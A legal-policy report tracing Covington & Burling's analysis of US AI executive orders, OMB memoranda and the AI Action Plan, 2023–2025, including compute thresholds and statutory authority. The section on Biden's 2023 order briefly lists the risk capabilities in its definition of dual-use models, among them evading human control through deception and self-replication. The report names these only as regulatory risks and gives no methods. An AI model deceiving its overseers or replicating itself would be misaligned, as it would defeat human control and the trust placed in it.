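# Covington &amp; Burling's analysis of US executive branch AI policy from Biden to Trump

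## Covington's reading of Biden's 2023 AI order

Covington & Burling, a law and lobbying firm in Washington, D.C., has followed White House policy on artificial intelligence (AI) since October 2023, first under President Joe Biden and then under President Donald Trump. It publishes its analysis on its blogs and in client alerts, which are public summaries of legal changes written for current and potential corporate clients.

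Most of the steps have been executive orders, which are a president's written instructions to federal agencies. A later president can revoke an order, and an order cannot by itself override state law. Overriding state law with federal law, which lawyers call preemption, requires a statute or a rule made under one. A president who wants to put duties on private companies also needs a legal power to do so, usually from a statute, so the choice of statute matters a good deal. Much of the detail on agencies' own conduct comes in binding memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees their spending and management.

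Covington has an interest in the policies it analyzes. The people who wrote its AI pieces lobby for technology companies and advise them on AI rules, according to their biographies, and the alerts concentrate on what such companies would have to do. Trump also acted against the firm in February 2025, when his memorandum *Suspension of Security Clearances and Evaluation of Government Contracts* (White House, 2025) directed agencies to suspend the clearances of Covington lawyers who had assisted Jack Smith, the special counsel who brought two criminal cases against Trump, and to end the firm's government engagements as far as the law allowed. Covington had given Smith free legal services, the Associated Press reported in *Trump moves to suspend security clearances of lawyers at DC law firm* (2025). Smith disclosed that they were worth $140,000, according to CNN (2025).

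### What companies had to report

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023, and Covington published its alert within days. Most of the order directed agencies to write guidelines and reports, but Section 4.2 applied directly to private companies, and Covington analyzed it most closely.

Under that section, the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model. This was the order's term for a large general-purpose model, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Covington quoted the definition but left out its examples: helping non-experts build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons,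 automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. It also left out a point of some practical importance to developers, that a model with these abilities met the definition even if the company shipped it with safeguards meant to block their use.

A reporting company had to describe its current and planned training activity, including how it protected the training process from attack. It also had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run a copy) and how it protected them. Finally, it had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws, and the measures it had taken in response.

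Covington was slightly inaccurate in writing that the order "requires red-teaming". Section 4.2(a) required companies to report test results but did not expressly require them to run tests. The error is understandable, because a duty to report results "based on guidance developed by NIST", the federal standards institute, seems to imply that companies will do the testing. Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy researcher, made a larger error when she told Congress in the Cato Institute's *White House Overreach on AI* that developers would have to submit to government-run red-teaming, which Section 4.2 does not require.

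The alert also did not mention that reporting was due to begin before the testing guidance was, or what companies had to report in the meantime. Commerce had 90 days to begin collecting reports, while NIST had 270 days to write the guidance. Until the guidance was ready, Biden ordered companies to report any tests they had already done on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

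The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This applied to individuals and other organizations as well as AI companies.

### How large a model had to be

Covington judged that the reporting duty "may not impact the majority of AI systems", because it covered models that both posed a serious risk and met the technical conditions in Section 4.2(b)(i). The alert does not give those conditions, which were interim thresholds to apply until Commerce set its own. A model met them if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A computing cluster met them if it sat in one data center, had internal networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum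 of 10^20 operations per second.

Engineers usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the model. Take a model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

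That is just under the reporting threshold. Training on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^26 operations, which is just over it. So a developer could build a very large model and, under the interim thresholds, not have to report it, which supports Covington's judgment. The same developer might still have to report its hardware. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at full theoretical speed, would finish the smaller training run in 900,000 seconds, or a little over ten days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so anyone training at this scale in a reasonable time would probably own or rent a reportable one.

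Covington read the order as covering only models that both posed a serious risk and crossed the compute threshold. The text is less clear, because its interim rule told Commerce to require compliance for "any model" above the threshold. For example, a biological model with 5 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens would use 1.2 × 10^23 operations. That exceeds the threshold for biological models, but the model falls short of the "tens of billions of parameters" in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Its developer would have to report under a literal reading of the interim rule, but not under Covington's reading. Commerce's later proposal for a permanent rule referred to dual-use foundation models "that meet technical conditions", which favors Covington's reading. In 2023, though, the firm was right to see ambiguity in the definition and to advise companies to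 ask the government how it would be applied.

Covington also judged that agency discretion could widen the duty. This follows from Section 4.2(b), in which Biden told Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. Commerce could have used the same power to raise the thresholds and narrow the duty, which the alert does not mention. Even if Commerce had left the thresholds unchanged, the duty would have covered more models each year as developers used more computing power for training.

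### The Defense Production Act as a basis

Biden invoked the Defense Production Act to impose the reporting duty. The Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president direct defense-related supply and collect information from industry. The order cites the Act without naming a provision. The Congressional Research Service explained in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) that Title I lets a president put government contracts ahead of other customers' orders, Title III offers loans and purchases to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions and various other powers. Title I is the part government contractors know best. Covington inferred that the "most relevant provision appears to be" 50 U.S.C. § 4555, which is in Title VII and is also cited as section 705 of the Act.

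The inference proved correct in September 2024, when Commerce proposed its permanent reporting rule and quoted § 4555(a) as its authority (Federal Register, 2024). Covington's blog post on the proposal, *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (Inside Government Contracts, 2024), therefore treated the reporting duty as a mandatory survey of the industrial base.

The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the president obtain information and reports from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as necessary or appropriate, "in his discretion", to administer or enforce the Act. Congress added in 2003 that this includes information for studies of how well US industry can support the national defense. Covington quoted only that addition, the narrower of the two grants. Before using the power, the government must define the scope and purpose of its inquiry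 and confirm that no adequate data exist elsewhere. It must keep confidential material secret unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

Critics thought that Biden had stretched the Act past its purpose. In February 2024, twenty state attorneys general, led by Utah's, argued in a letter to Commerce that the Act lets a president order the production of defense materials but not supervise the development of a new technology. At a hearing the next month, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace, asked what the reports had to do with defense production and called the use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified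 that the order turned a law for encouraging production into one for curtailing innovation. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, defended the order in his opening statement as a balance of innovation and equity but did not address the statutory argument. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo apparently did not address it either when Representative Jay Obernolte raised it that June. According to *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group opposed to the rule, she answered by citing other uses of the Act, such as semiconductors.

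The objection about production is weak against § 4555, which lets the government gather information without ordering anything made. Mehra (2025) made a more careful version of the objection in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Mehra accepted that § 4555 was the plausible source of the power and that its language was broad, but argued that the discretion extends only to administering the Act, which exists to secure goods and services for the national defense. Because AI was not in short supply, Mehra thought the reports looked like preparation for future regulation. Mehra added that, under the major questions doctrine, courts might hesitate to find such a significant power in an old statute unless Congress had clearly granted it.

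Part of this argument relies on the wrong passages. Mehra quoted the order's opening sections, which set out its purpose and principles, to show that the reports served general social aims such as fighting bias and labeling AI content. But Section 4.2(a) states its own purpose, which includes national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure, and the Act's definition of national defense also covers critical infrastructure. Commerce later tied the reports to defense by arguing that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether the underlying models were available, reliable and secure.

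Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that the legal basis was sound even if one disliked the policy. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for matters far from munitions, including supplying natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. Bullock conceded that Biden's demand for reports "on an ongoing basis" was new, since the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of a single industry, including one of AI in 1994. The Act does not forbid a continuing survey, but its requirement to define an inquiry's scope and purpose beforehand fits a bounded study more easily than a standing duty to report whose questions can change. This was probably the strongest ground for a court challenge. Bullock expected no challenge because the companies best placed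 to sue had not objected in principle, and Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 removed the reason for one.

Mace also complained that the new powers had "no logical sunset". The order had no end date, but the Act does. As of August 2026, most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service. A House committee had voted 41 to 0 to advance a bill extending them to 2031. The power in § 4555 is worded to last two years longer than the Act.

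### Cloud providers and their foreign customers

The rest of Section 4.2 dealt with companies that rent out computing power over the internet. Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report to the government whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The interim test combined the two earlier thresholds, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the reportable size. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to give the same information to the US provider, which would have to cut off any reseller that refused.

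Covington attributed these duties, like the others, to the Defense Production Act, but Sections 4.2(c) to (e) actually rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That act lets a president control dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency, and the order relied on an emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Barack Obama declared in 2015. The difference would have mattered to a cloud company considering a lawsuit, because the objections to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act do not apply to the cloud rules.

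The firm's third and most far-reaching judgment was that providers might need "what effectively amounts to a know-your-customer program", meaning identity checks like those banks run before opening an account. The order's text supports this. Commerce had 180 days to propose rules requiring US providers to make their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign person who opened an account. The resellers would record names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used for access. No compute threshold applied, so the checks would have covered a foreign shop renting a web server as well as a laboratory training a frontier model. Commerce could exempt providers for particular resellers or types of account, which left the burden uncertain.

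Covington also offered its readers some reassurance by noting that Trump had ordered similar identity rules in January 2021, on his last full day in office, and that Commerce had got no further than an advance notice asking for comments.

### The rest of the order

Connolly counted more than 100 actions for more than 50 agencies. Covington's alert ends with a table of 26 of them, including nine assigned to Commerce or its agency NIST. The selection below shows the range, with day counts converted to calendar dates.

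| Agency | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | Set up an AI task force | January 28, 2024 |
| State | Streamline visas for people with critical technical skills | January 28, 2024 |
| Treasury | Report on how financial firms should manage AI cybersecurity risks | March 28, 2024 |
| Labor | Publish studies and best practices on AI and workers | April 27, 2024 |
| Homeland Security | Work NIST's AI risk framework into guidelines for critical infrastructure | April 27, 2024 |
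| Commerce | Report on labeling and detecting AI-made content | June 26, 2024 |
| NIST | Issue guidelines for safe development and red-teaming | July 26, 2024 |
| Energy | Plan tools and facilities for evaluating models | July 26, 2024 |
| Justice | Report on AI in criminal justice | October 29, 2024 |

The order directed OMB to tell agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and OMB had already released a draft policy when the alert appeared. Biden only "encouraged" the Federal Trade Commission to act on competition and the Federal Communications Commission to act on communications networks. The alert doesn't explain this wording, but the order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulatory agencies, which presidents had traditionally not commanded in this way.

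Covington told operators of power grids, banks and hospitals that Homeland Security would write NIST's risk framework into its guidelines. It could have misled these clients by not mentioning the next paragraph of the order, which gave officials 240 days from the completion of those guidelines to start making all or part of them mandatory. If Homeland Security met its own deadline, that period would end on December 23, 2024, four weeks before Biden left office.

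## Carrying out the order, and its revocation in January 2025

Covington followed the agencies' work on Biden's order in monthly blog posts. In November 2023, it added AI to an existing series on Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order. Covington wrote that these early posts covered "particularly" the provisions on cybersecurity, secure software and government contractors. Most of the authors advise such contractors, so the posts are a selection for those clients rather than a full record. Covington began a separate AI series with *August 2024 Developments Under President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024).

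### What the monthly posts recorded

A typical post briefly describes a handful of agency publications, often with a deadline for comments. Covington's *February 2024 Developments Under President Biden's Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2024) includes two items on AI. The first reports that the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, invited agencies to apply for money to buy AI products. It promised a faster review for projects of up to $6 million and 18 months, but agencies had to expect to repay at least half the money over five years. The second reports that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public about the risks and benefits of AI models whose weights anyone can download.

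NTIA's questions led to a July 2024 report that recommended monitoring open models for risks but not restricting them yet, according to Covington's *July 2024 Developments Under President Biden's Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2024). OMB issued its guidance on agencies' own use of AI on March 28, 2024, the order's deadline. In August it told agencies to submit lists of their AI uses by December 16. By October 4, at least 31 agencies had published plans for complying with the guidance, according to the firm's count in *September 2024 Developments Under President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024).

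The agencies completed most of what Biden asked of them. Mintz's *Federal Agencies Take Sweeping Action on AI in Accordance with AI EO* (2024) reported the White House's announcement on April 29, 2024, that they had finished every task due within 180 days on schedule. The White House was assessing its own administration, but that September the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that several agencies had fully met the requirements it checked. Those requirements concerned management and hiring, and were among the easier ones for an agency to meet. By December, Covington put the number of completed actions at over 100.

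The posts rarely mention delays. Covington's *November 2024 Developments Under President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024) noted that NIST's final report on labeling and detecting AI-made content, published on November 20, fulfilled the order. It did not mention that the report had been due on June 26. NIST had published a draft in April and may have given the White House a finished version on time.

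Nearly all the completed work consisted of reports, guidance, meetings and instructions to the agencies themselves. Commerce's two main rules for private companies progressed more slowly.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

The first rule came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys of defense-related industry. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29, proposed to carry out both Trump's January 2021 order on checking the identity of foreign cloud customers and Biden's order, which added foreign resellers and AI training.

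The proposal covered every US company that rents out servers or storage, including resellers. BIS estimated that it would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The upper figure adds all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers to the 25 main providers, although BIS thought most of those resellers did not sell cloud services.

Each provider would have to write and run a program to verify its foreign customers' identities, and keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account. Once a year it would certify to Commerce that the program was up to date and disclose how often it had failed to verify someone. It would also have to make its foreign resellers run similar programs. If it had evidence that a reseller was not doing so, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

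A provider would have to file an AI report whenever it knew that a deal with a foreign person could let that person train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would disclose the training run's existence and give the same identifying details that Biden wanted resellers to record. A provider would also break the rule if it failed to report a run it should have known about, so providers would have had a reason to watch what customers did with rented chips.

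BIS planned to set the technical conditions, including how large a model had to be, in interpretive rules, which agencies can generally issue without asking for public comment. It invited comments on the definition, but it could later have covered many more customers without consulting the public.

Commerce could also have barred or restricted accounts from an entire foreign country if many people there used US cloud services for cyberattacks. When it asked for views on identity checks in 2021, some of the 21 commenters doubted the checks would work, because skilled attackers would get around them. Others feared that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. BIS offered exemptions to providers with good security programs, which would reduce the cost but not resolve the concern about skilled attackers.

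The proposal confirmed Covington's 2023 forecast of a know-your-customer program, a term BIS also used. In its post on the proposal, Covington correctly attributed most of the identity checks to Trump's order and the AI reports to Biden's. The distinction mattered a year later, when Trump revoked only Biden's order.

### Quarterly reports on models and clusters

Inside Global Tech (2024), another Covington blog, reported in January 2024 that Commerce was "expected to issue rules" by the end of the month on reporting advanced models and computing clusters. BIS instead met the deadline with a mandatory survey, issued on January 26, of the companies that it had found to be building potential dual-use foundation models or making plans to build them. Major AI developers and computing providers had submitted their first responses by September, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New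 Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

The proposed rule followed on September 9, more than seven months later than Covington had expected. It would have applied to US individuals and organizations that did either of two things, or intended to:

- train a model using more than 10^26 operations;
- acquire, develop or possess a cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second.

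According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the companies would notify BIS every quarter of their plans for the next six months, and BIS would then send them questions. The questions would cover the subjects in Biden's order, chiefly the security of training and model weights and the results of red-teaming. Companies that had completed the January survey would only have to report changes.

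BIS kept the order's main threshold for models but changed the one for clusters. It tripled the required networking speed, which would exclude some clusters with slower networks. It also dropped the condition that the machines sit in one data center, so clusters spread over several sites could be covered. Finally, it specified that the maximum computing speed was "without sparsity". Makers may advertise a higher speed for chips that can skip zeros in a calculation, and BIS would have ignored that higher figure.

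Covington's two posts on the proposal each contain a mistake about units, so a client deciding whether to report would have needed to check the rule itself. The post on September's developments gave the training threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*, when it is a total number of operations. A cluster that fast would be a million times faster than the reporting threshold for clusters, so a reader who took the post literally would conclude that the rule applied to nobody. The Inside Government Contracts post got the training threshold right but left "per second" out of the cluster threshold, which is a rate.

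The firm's advice to contractors was more useful. BIS had written that the survey would help the government decide whether to invest in the defense industry's AI. Covington inferred that officials might use the answers to find products they were eager to buy, gaps they would pay to fill, and models secure enough for national defense. A contractor could therefore use its report partly to present itself to a customer. The inference was speculative, but it follows fairly directly from BIS's stated reasons.

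Commerce had not finalized either rule when Biden left office, and it does not appear to have done so since. In 2023 Covington correctly predicted what the agencies would try to do, but developers ended up answering a survey, and the identity checks Covington expected for cloud customers never took effect.

### The election and the revocation

In December 2024 Covington reported that people in the AI industry expected Trump to revoke Biden's order, as the Republican platform had promised in July. The firm itself predicted that the new administration would probably halt the rule on quarterly reports, and that support for private innovation, research and competition with China would continue. It was unsure whether Trump would keep the 100 or more completed actions.

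Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He used Executive Order 14148, which revoked dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda and set no new AI policy. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, referred to here as the January 2025 order, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told three advisers to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that conflicted with this policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind the conflicting actions, where the law allowed.

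The January 2025 order also called for an AI Action Plan within 180 days, or by July 22. *February 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025), Covington's second monthly post on the new administration, wrongly put the deadline in mid-October. It correctly gave March 15 as the closing date for public comments, a date that mattered more to clients.

### What revocation left standing

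Trump needed the review because revoking an executive order cancels the president's instructions but does not undo what agencies have already done under them. The effect depended on the kind of action:

| Action under Biden's order | Effect of the revocation |
|---|---|
| Unfinished tasks | Agencies no longer had to do them |
| Finished reports and voluntary guidance | None, though agencies could withdraw them |
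| OMB memoranda | None until OMB replaced them in April 2025 |
| Proposed rules | Commerce lost Biden's instruction but kept its powers under statute |
| Final rules | None, since repeal normally takes a new rule |
| Contracts and agreements | None, since their own terms govern how they end |

A contractor that had agreed in 2024 to test an AI product for an agency still had to do so after the order was revoked, unless the agency changed the contract. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, had signed agreements with two AI companies in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before release. Those agreements didn't lapse with the order either.

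The revocation affected the two proposed rules differently. BIS was no longer instructed to collect quarterly reports, but it had drafted the reporting requirement as an amendment to its existing regulations on industry surveys. It could probably still survey AI companies under the Defense Production Act. The cloud proposal lost Biden's additions on AI training and foreign resellers. Its core, the identity checks on providers' own foreign customers, came from Trump's 2021 order, which he left in place, so revoking Biden's order did not end the whole proposal.

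Hunton Andrews Kurth, another law firm, was more cautious. It wrote in *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (National Law Review, 2025) that it was unclear which actions agencies should halt and whether the revocation affected final rules based even partly on Biden's order. Its two examples were Commerce's limits on exports of advanced AI chips and models, known as the AI diffusion rule, and a health department rule on the transparency of algorithms in medical software.

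Hunton was right that nobody could yet know what the review would find, but its examples were legally safer than it implied, because neither rule depended on the order for its validity. The diffusion rule rests on export control legislation, and the health department had proposed its rule in April 2023, six months before Biden signed the order. Commerce had to act separately against the diffusion rule, announcing in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

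### Biden's order on data centers

Biden had signed one more AI order six days before leaving office. Executive Order 14141 directed the Defense and Energy Departments each to lease at least three federal sites to private companies by the end of 2027, for AI data centers and the clean power plants to run them. Inside Energy & Environment (2025) reported that, in return, the companies would have to pay for construction and environmental review, obtain enough new clean power to meet the data centers' needs, and sign agreements with the AI Safety Institute to collaborate on research and evaluate the risks of their models.

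Covington wrote at the time that Trump would decide whether to keep or rescind the order. He did not include it in the January 20 revocations, and the firm noted afterward that it remained in force. But Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14318, on faster permits for data centers.

Trump kept the idea of building on federal land, and the Energy Department named four sites the next day. But he dropped the clean power requirement and the duty to work with the AI Safety Institute. The new order favors gas, coal, nuclear and other plants that can run around the clock. Federal land was still on offer to companies, but on quite different terms from those Covington had summarized.

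### How much of Biden's technology policy survived

In March 2025 Covington suggested that the reviews Trump had ordered were a sign that he would keep, and perhaps strengthen, some of Biden's technology policies. The best evidence was in investment policy. Biden had restricted US investment in Chinese AI, and Lee and colleagues reported that Trump's memorandum of February 21 set out plans for new rules to halt it. Congress later wrote limits on investment in Chinese technology into the annual defense act of December 2025.

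Covington reported that Trump amended Biden's last cybersecurity order in June 2025 instead of revoking it. He removed several of its requirements, including some on how software suppliers prove to the government that their products are secure.

The suggestion turned out to be mostly wrong about chip exports. Trump abandoned the diffusion rule, and in December 2025 he announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful AI chip than Biden's controls had allowed, to approved customers in China.

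## Rules for federal agencies and the AI Action Plan

OMB's two memoranda on AI outlasted Biden's order by about ten weeks. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, governed how agencies used AI. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18, governed how they bought it.

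On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced both earlier memoranda. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers how they buy it. All four memoranda bind agencies rather than companies, but a company that wants to sell AI to the government has to accept the contract terms the memoranda require.

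### What OMB kept and what it changed

| Subject | Under Biden | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officer | Every agency needs one | Same |
| Risk categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Uses presumed risky | Two lists of 14 | One list of 15 |
| Required safeguards | 9, plus 6 more for rights-impacting AI | 7 |
| Waivers | Chief AI Officer may grant them | Same |
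| Other relief | Extensions of up to a year | Exemption for pilots |
| Training on agency data | Recommended ban without the agency's consent | Contracts to ban it for non-public data without consent |
| Vendor lock-in | Agencies to guard against it | Same |
| American AI | Less emphasis, according to Covington | Agencies to maximize its use |
| Deadline for safeguards | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
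| Start for most new solicitations | March 23, 2025 | September 30, 2025 |

Under M-24-10, AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to services. It was safety-impacting if its output could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Trump's OMB merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI and kept the "principal basis" test, but left out harm to the environment. It also dropped several uses from the list presumed risky, including election security, tenant screening and detecting student cheating. Education and housing remain in the general definition, so an agency might still have to treat some of these uses as high-impact.

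The grounds for a waiver are the same. A Chief AI Officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system if applying the safeguard would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days.

An agency that had missed the December 1, 2024 deadline was supposed to stop using the AI in question unless it had an extension or waiver. M-25-21 gave it until April 2026. Most of M-24-18's contract terms had applied to new solicitations (invitations to bid) for only eleven days when OMB rescinded them. Solicitations issued over the next six months were not subject to the terms of either M-24-18 or M-25-22, although M-25-22 could apply to the resulting contracts when agencies extended them.

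### A tool that ranks disability claims

Suppose an agency buys a tool that reads applications for disability benefits and ranks them by how likely each applicant is to qualify. Examiners work from the top of the list and make every final decision.

Under M-24-10, the agency would first have to classify the tool. OMB presumed that AI was rights-impacting if it controlled or significantly influenced decisions about eligibility for critical government services. A ranking that shows examiners a predicted answer could well sway them, so the presumption would probably apply. Only the Chief AI Officer could set the presumption aside, and only after a documented risk assessment. The agency would have to report that decision to OMB and publish a summary.

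If the tool was rights-impacting, the agency would have to take these steps before using it:

1. Write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, risks, data and expected benefits, such as shorter waits.
2. Test the tool in realistic conditions, and have someone who did not help develop it review the results.
3. Check whether the tool performs worse for some demographic groups or uses other details as proxies for traits such as race and age, and correct harmful disparities.
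4. Consult the people affected, which here would include disabled applicants.

Once the tool was running, the agency would have to monitor it, review it at least once a year, train the examiners and tell applicants about it. Applicants could opt out where practicable, which here might mean joining the queue by filing date. If the tool's use led to a rejection, the agency would have to notify the applicant and explain any right to appeal. But the agency could try to avoid this duty by arguing that the examiner's judgment caused the rejection, since the duty applied only when use of the AI "results in" an adverse decision.

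The presumption in M-25-21 is narrower. OMB presumes that AI used to decide benefit claims is high-impact only if it serves as a principal basis for a decision. An official could argue that the ranking only sets the order of work, and OMB notes that AI can be part of deciding claims without being high-impact. The official could not rely only on a human making the final decision, because OMB recognizes that AI can be high-impact even with human oversight. The official would have to send the Chief AI Officer a written explanation, which the officer could overrule. The agency would again have to publish a summary.

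Even if the tool were high-impact, the agency could start with a pilot. Pilots are exempt from the safeguards if they are small and brief, the Chief AI Officer certifies them, and the agency still applies the safeguards where practicable. Applicants must be able to opt in and out when possible.

To put the tool into full use, the agency would have to test it, write an impact assessment and get an independent review. An official would have to sign off on the remaining risk. The agency would then monitor the tool, train and oversee the examiners, collect feedback, and offer human review and an appeal "when appropriate". The last requirement would change little, because federal disability programs already let applicants appeal a denial and OMB allows agencies to use existing procedures.

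A rejected applicant mainly loses information, because M-25-21 does not require the agency to tell applicants that AI played a part in a decision. Applicants who don't know AI was used can hardly challenge its role on appeal. The agency also no longer has to offer an opt-out after the pilot or compare the tool's performance across demographic groups. It must still plan for any unlawful discrimination it anticipates and list the tool in a public inventory, but few applicants would think to look there.

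Neither memorandum creates rights for the public, so an applicant could not sue an agency just for ignoring these safeguards.

### Terms for companies that sell AI

Trump's OMB was slightly stricter than Biden's about training on government data. Biden's OMB listed a ban on such training as a best practice in M-24-18. In M-25-22, Trump's OMB told agencies to ensure that contracts permanently prohibit vendors from using non-public agency data, or the outputs it produces, to train commercial models without explicit consent.

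OMB was concerned about vendor lock-in under both presidents. An agency is locked in when switching vendors would cost too much, for example because only the current vendor can read its data or run its model. M-25-22 calls for contract terms on moving data and models to another vendor, transferring knowledge and making prices clear, so a contractor should expect to help a competitor take over.

M-25-22 omits M-24-18's provision that vendors report serious AI incidents within 72 hours, or in a timely manner depending on severity. It adds a policy of buying AI "developed and produced in the United States", but OMB did not define this phrase or set a penalty for buying foreign AI. A US company that partly trained its model abroad could not tell from the memorandum whether the model qualified.

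Covington's *OMB Releases Requirements for Responsible AI Procurement by Federal Agencies* (2024) gave contractors sensible warnings about M-24-18. Each agency could decide for itself what counted as a "serious" incident, so a company with several government customers might face several standards. Agencies would also ask for more documents, so Covington advised companies to mark proprietary information carefully.

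But Covington sometimes presented recommendations as duties. It wrote that agencies "must" include contract terms that would help them find out how a model was trained, including by requesting training logs. OMB wrote that agencies "should" include such terms and "may consider" requesting the logs. Covington also described checks on a vendor's data supply chain as required, when OMB had only recommended them. A contractor relying on the alert would have overestimated what it had to hand over.

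### Whether the policy fundamentally changed

The White House presented the April memoranda as a break with Biden's policy. They "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction", according to the announcement in the Benton Institute's *Fact Sheet*. In a White House (2025) release, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

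Covington saw more continuity, writing that the new memoranda built on Biden's and on an order Trump had signed in 2020, though they differed significantly in some areas. It stressed the loss of the extra safeguards for rights-impacting AI, the preference for American products, and the absence of any mention of NIST, which it called a "sharp contrast". Biden's OMB had encouraged agencies to draw on NIST's AI risk framework.

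The texts mostly support Covington's analysis. Its claim that M-25-21 dropped the duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination was a little too strong, since agencies must still plan for possible unlawful discrimination and monitor for breaches of civil rights law. Its post also left out the start dates and the exemption for pilot programs, both of which a company selling to agencies would want to know.

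The White House's claim is exaggerated. The officers, inventories, impact assessments and waivers all remained, partly because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance regardless of who was president. The Federation of American Scientists found similar elements in M-25-21, within a "more flexible, agency-driven model". OMB substantially changed only the protection of individuals from unfair decisions. Otherwise, it mainly gave agencies more time and let lower-ranking officials judge and accept risks.

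### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan, which the January 2025 order had required, on July 23, 2025. Covington's summary on its Inside Energy & Environment blog counted 103 recommended actions under three pillars:

- **Accelerating AI innovation.** Regulators would let companies try out AI under relaxed rules, and the Federal Trade Commission would review investigations begun under Biden.
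- **Building American AI infrastructure.** Agencies would speed up permits for data centers, open federal land to them and strengthen the power grid.
- **Leading in international diplomacy and security.** The government would promote exports of American AI, enforce chip controls more strictly and test frontier models for national security risks.

The plan contains only recommendations, but on the day it was released, Trump signed three executive orders that made some of them mandatory for agencies. The table is based on Covington's account.

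| Subject | Recommended in the plan | Ordered on July 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models bought by agencies | Contract only with developers who keep their models objective | OMB to issue guidance within 120 days; agencies to add contract terms |
| Data centers | Create new exemptions from environmental review | Agencies to identify usable exemptions within 10 days |
| AI exports | Offer allies packages of US chips, models and software | Commerce to set up an export program |
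| NIST's risk framework | Remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change | Nothing |
| State AI laws | Consider them in funding decisions; look for conflicts with federal communications law | Nothing |

Covington generally kept this distinction clear, writing that the plan "recommends" or "calls for" an action. But it overstated the plan's effect when it wrote that the plan "eliminates" diversity considerations from federal AI frameworks and "mandates" that AI systems pursue objective truth. NIST would have to revise its framework before those considerations were removed. Only the order on language models created duties about truthfulness, and those duties applied to government purchases.

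The plan's recommendations on state AI laws came in the same month that the Senate rejected a moratorium on enforcing those laws. The plan called on OMB to have agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds, which are grants whose recipients an agency chooses. Agencies would limit what they gave to states whose rules might make the money less effective. The plan also called on the Federal Communications Commission to identify state AI rules that interfered with its work under the Communications Act.

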